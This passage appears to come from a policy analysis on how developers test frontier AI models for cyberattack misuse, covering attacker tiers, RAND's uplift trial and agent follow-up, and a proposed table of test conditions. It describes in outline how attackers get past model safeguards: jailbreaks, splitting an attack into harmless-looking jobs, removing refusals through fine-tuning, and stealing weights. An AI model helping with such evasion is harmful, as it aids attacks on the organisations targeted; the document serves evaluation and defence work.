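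*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two danger signs that the Forum's members largely agree on. One is a model that significantly helps people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Members have not agreed on what "significantly" means, so each company sets its own threshold.

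The Forum also found that its members' policies generally set no threshold for how much a model helps highly skilled, well-funded hackers, although these hackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's policy is a partial exception, because its "Critical" level covers a model that lets expert, well-funded attackers develop new ways to beat hardened targets. But the policies mostly concern novices, so a developer could follow its own policy without ever assessing how much its model would help an intelligence agency.

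According to the Forum, developers commonly run cyber tests before adding any safety measures, after adding them, and again close to release. These tests could provide much of the evidence needed to assess different kinds of attackers, if developers worked out which results apply to which attackers.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers several versions of a model, including the most advanced, widely used ones and those with few or no safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires testers' methods to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. To meet that requirement, a developer has to decide who those people are.

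The code precisely defines one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure. This almost exactly matches RAND's OC3 tier. But the definition covers outsiders who might break into the developer's systems, and someone who misuses the finished model may be very different.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, with four or five tiers for each.

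| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What testers can decide from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Whether to stop at prompts or also fine-tune the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant about hacking | Has mastered the field and innovates | Which steps to give the model as hints |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more | Whether to use one session or many, with divided roles |
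| Infrastructure | Publicly available equipment and software | Large, permanent facilities | Which machines and tools to provide |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much to spend on the test |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | How long to allow, including time to learn the setup |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models, which Zhang keeps separate from knowledge of hacking. A machine learning student might be good with models but know little about hacking, while someone experienced at breaking into corporate networks might know little about models. The student needs a model with hacking knowledge, and the experienced hacker needs one that works with little setup.

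Zhang illustrates the method with a criminal gang of five. It has between $50,000 and $1 million, rents its infrastructure, knows little about its targets and wants a payoff within a week. On RAND's scale, the gang would have the money of an OC3 operation but the time of an OC1, so neither tier fits. Zhang suggests testing over several connected sessions whether the model speeds up the gang's research on targets and reduces the expertise it needs. A tester could also limit hours instead of tokens, since the gang can afford to run many copies of a model at once but can't wait a month for the result.

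The tiers are less reliable than they look. Zhang based the money tiers mainly on what terrorists have spent on plots, which is a weak guide to hackers' budgets. The gang in the example doesn't fit perfectly either, because it gets the "Advanced" tier for technical sophistication but Zhang describes its skill with AI as "intermediate". Two testers could easily assign the same gang to different tiers, though they would at least be able to see where they disagreed.

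The attributes also omit which model the attacker can get, which is a bigger gap when comparing states with criminals. This matters less for Zhang's main subject, the release of open-weight models, because everyone can download the same file. With a closed model, a government and a criminal may get very different versions, and neither money nor skill fully explains the difference. North Korea has far more of both than a small American security firm, but the firm can apply for Mythos.

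### RAND's trial with 157 people

Most hacking tests measure what a model does by itself or with experts running it. The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial to find out what less skilled attackers gain from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, and a randomly chosen half could use AI.

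The participants included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in security. They worked through three simulated attacks, each a start-to-finish chain of tasks involving networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The AI group used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost everyone failed the two harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

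The trial was fairly small for detecting a benefit to novices. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and a real benefit of 18 percentage points, or seven people, could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The result can't rule out that chatbots helped novices with the easiest attack. It is stronger evidence that chatbots didn't get novices through the harder ones.

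Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. Help getting started may matter a lot for a petty criminal, because someone who would have given up after ten minutes might keep trying.

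Refusals hindered people but didn't stop them. Half of the volunteers with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 per cent of those, or about one in five of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal might be more persistent than a volunteer, but would also risk losing the account.

Participants in the trial, most of them not experts, used chatbots with ordinary safeguards for up to eight hours. The trial was therefore a good test of what a petty criminal with a chatbot account could do in late 2025. It did not test the underlying models' full ability or what a criminal could do with a model that doesn't refuse requests.

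### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June, but the follow-up describes AI as it stood in April. The trial's reassuring finding was therefore out of date before it was published. The agent that outperformed the trial's participants came only about three months after the last of them took part.

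RAND used newer models than the trial had, along with Claude Code, which could run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. The trial's participants had to do much of that themselves. RAND made both changes at once, so nobody can tell from these results how much each contributed. Together, they removed the need for most of the skills that the participants lacked.

The follow-up also had no novices. RAND's researchers could recognize a hung process, but a beginner might not. One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target, so some solutions may not have started from scratch. Nobody was defending the targets. Even so, a beginner who could install Claude Code would probably have done far better than the people in the trial.

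Anthropic could still have cut off that beginner with a ban, at least until June. That month Zhipu published GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. RAND tested only Claude models, so GLM-5.2 might not solve the same challenges, but a downloaded model could probably solve many of them by the time the follow-up came out.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

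The trial hinted that AI helps novices more than skilled people, but a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 teams that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without, while less skilled teams did not see gains that large.

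This is weaker evidence than RAND's because Hack The Box didn't randomly assign which teams used an agent, so the teams that brought one may have been better prepared in other ways. But both results can be true, because beginners gain by completing easy attacks they couldn't complete before, while experts gain by completing many more attacks in the same time.

Attackers who lack skill can partly make up for it by spending more on compute. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

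### Test conditions for four attackers

The table below combines the evidence on access, cost and skill, and is not an existing standard. To use it, a developer would test its new model in whatever form each attacker could get it, then compare the result with the baseline, which is what that attacker could already do.

| Attacker | Model | Safeguards | Budget | Human skill | Baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
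| Petty criminal (OC1–OC2) | Best open-weight model; ordinary commercial models | Refusals removed on open models; all on for commercial ones, with public jailbreaks | $1,000 and $10,000 | A novice with a ready-made agent | The same novice with older open-weight models and free tools | Can afford tokens but lacks expertise |
| Ransomware group (OC3) | Best open-weight model, fine-tuned; ordinary commercial models | None on open models; all on for commercial ones | Up to $1 million | Ten professionals | The same team with its present tools and an unmodified open model | Can rent servers and hire an engineer, but can't train a frontier model |
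| State without a frontier developer (OC4) | Best open-weight model, trained on secret data; commercial models; a stolen frontier model as a separate case | None on open or stolen models; all on for commercial ones | Up to $10 million | Up to 100 specialists | The same specialists with their own exploits and an older open model | Has skill and secrets but depends on foreign models |
| State with a frontier developer (OC4–OC5) | Best domestic model, released or not, trained for hacking | None | $10 million or more | Specialists with secret exploits | The same specialists with the previous private model | Can have the developer remove refusals |

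Where a row lists several models, testers should try each one and report the best result, since an attacker would use whichever worked. For China, the last row means Chinese companies' best models, which have trailed American ones at hacking.

The choice of models and safeguards for the petty criminal has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's banned accounts, the hijacked servers and the tools on underground forums all show criminals using commercial or open-weight models. RAND's trial supports testing with a novice, but the case for including a ready-made agent is based on more recent examples, such as the hacking frameworks that Britain's NCSC blamed for the rise in AI attacks.

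Leaks and exposed servers show ransomware groups using ordinary chatbots and coding agents. No public case shows one using a fine-tuned private model, so that condition is an inference from what such a group could afford. The row for a state without a developer also mixes documented and possible conditions. Anthropic caught Russian spies using Claude, but no public evidence confirms that such a state has trained a model on secret exploits or stolen a frontier model.

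The last row relies most on inference. OpenAI showed that further training can nearly eliminate refusals on advanced hacking requests, and the US government has less-restricted models for other purposes. Neither fact proves that an agency uses such a model to break into networks.

All the budgets come from RAND's definitions and don't measure what attackers spend on AI. The baselines are also a judgement. Murray and colleagues compared attackers who use AI with attackers who get no real benefit from it, which made sense when their data came mostly from earlier years. By late 2026, using that comparison to test a new model would count help that criminals could already get from models they can download. It would still be the right comparison for measuring how much AI as a whole has helped attackers.

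### GPT-6 Astra in each row

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is dangerous to a company much like the one in Zero Energy, a simulated network, depends heavily on the kind of attacker. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra took over that network in all eleven of its completed runs.

The condition to test for a petty criminal is Astra with all its safeguards on. In that condition, it completed only 7.4 per cent of OpenAI's requests for simulated attacks. A jailbreak might raise that rate, but using an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is easier and carries no risk of a ban. Astra therefore probably adds little to what petty criminals can already do. They could do more once somebody published an open-weight model as good as Astra, perhaps around February 2027.

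A ransomware group gets the same version but has professionals who can disguise an attack as a series of harmless jobs. It can also buy a foothold in the company. Neither Zero Energy nor OpenAI's refusal tests measured how far skilled people could get this way before OpenAI banned them, so the danger is unknown. Finding out would take a trial in which professionals use the production model.

For a state such as North Korea, which condition to test depends on whether its hackers can steal the model's weights. With an account under a false name, they could do about as well as the ransomware group, or somewhat better. If they stole the weights, the Zero Energy result would apply to them almost directly. Astra's danger in this row depends more on OpenAI's security than on the model's refusals.

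An American agency could in principle get Astra from OpenAI without safeguards, so for this attacker the model is clearly capable of the attack. But the agency could surely have broken into such a company without Astra, so the model mostly changes the cost and number of attacks.

Speed may also partly make up for Astra's poor stealth. Zhang cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. An agent that finishes in two days, as Astra typically did on Zero Energy, could be gone before many companies noticed, unless it were much easier to detect than a human intruder.

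If OpenAI published Astra's weights, most differences in access would disappear, because every attacker could have the same model without filters. Attackers would then differ only in budget, skill and secret data.

### The case for a single worst-case test

A developer might object that four sets of tests are unnecessary. It could instead remove every safeguard, give the model to its best experts with a large budget, and see what they can do. Any real attacker would probably do worse, so the developer would not have to guess who might attack, and couldn't make its model look safe by assuming a weak attacker.

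NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, warns that organisations may be unable to accurately simulate an attacker's resources, time or expertise. A worst-case test doesn't require an accurate simulation, as long as the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. It also covers a leak or theft that nobody predicted.

Testing an unrestricted model in expert hands first is most useful when the model fails. If it can't break into a network, a novice with a restricted version almost certainly can't either, and the developer can skip testing the other combinations. But the developer would need about 300 failures in a row to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the success rate is below 1 per cent.

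But frontier models now often succeed. A developer can't learn from an upper limit of 100 per cent whether its filters protect a hospital from petty criminals, or whether it should spend more on classifiers or on guarding the weights. For Astra, a single worst-case test would have given the same alarming result for all four attackers.

The strongest attackers also don't necessarily cause the most harm. Murray and colleagues calculate expected harm from four factors:

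expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10,000 petty criminals each attack 100 companies a year. If a model raises their chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, it causes 10,000 more break-ins. A state that attacks 50 targets can gain at most 50 more break-ins, though each might do far more damage. A worst-case test measures only the most capable attacker's chance of success.

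*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability scores also don't measure whether attackers have any reason to adopt the model. It notes that language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Writing the email had probably never been the hard part. Criminals have since taken up AI much more widely, but a model's skill at a single task still doesn't show that attackers have a reason to use it.

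It therefore makes sense to run the worst-case test first. If the model fails convincingly, the developer can stop there. If it succeeds, the tests in the other rows show which attackers could repeat that success and what would prevent them. These extra automated tests cost little compared with training a frontier model. Trials with people take longer, so a developer might save those for the attackers whose results are most uncertain.

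For the last row, even a very thorough test gives only a minimum, because the testers lack the agency's secret exploits.

### Access that changes every few months

Another objection is that a fixed table will soon be wrong. A new open-weight model can immediately change which models petty criminals have, and RAND's two studies reached opposite conclusions within months of each other. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that rate too.

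The tasks that frontier models can manage become nearly three times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and nearly six times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a developer that reassesses its models every six months, the longest gap Microsoft allows for its most advanced ones, could be relying on results from when frontier models managed tasks less than half as long.

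The table names types of model rather than particular products because the products change quickly. The "best open-weight model" was GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. The tiers change more slowly because they describe attackers' money, people and time. A petty criminal will probably still have about $1,000 next year, even if that buys a much better model.

Testers should still date every result and repeat the test when something important changes. A new leading open-weight model would be a reason to redo the first three rows. A much better agent program would be too, even without a new model, as RAND's follow-up and Booz Allen's harness both suggest. If someone leaked a frontier model's weights, testers would need to redo every row immediately.

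Developers can also use the last row to prepare for changes in the first. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a petty criminal whose downloaded model is five months behind the frontier can attempt tasks about half as long as those a frontier model can handle. In another five months, the criminal should be able to download a model that matches today's frontier.

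### States on ordinary accounts

State hackers such as the Chinese group GTG-1002 have used ordinary Claude accounts, so the table might also seem to exaggerate the difference between states and criminals. But a test of the production model would cover such attacks only if skilled people did the testing.

In the second half of 2025, GTG-1002 and RAND's volunteers both used commercial models with safeguards on. The volunteers mostly failed to complete an attack, while GTG-1002 broke into a handful of real organisations. Their models and tools were not identical, and GTG-1002 also had skilled operators and a purpose-built framework. A tester who recorded only "production model, safeguards on" would have treated the two conditions as the same.

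Testers should therefore include commercial accounts when testing for states as well as criminals, and the table lists them for every attacker except a state with its own developer. Such a state may also use them, as GTG-1002 did, but a less restricted model of similar ability would help it at least as much. For the other attackers, testers should run the production model at least twice, once with a novice who asks for help directly and once with professionals who have their own framework and several weeks to find what the safeguards miss.
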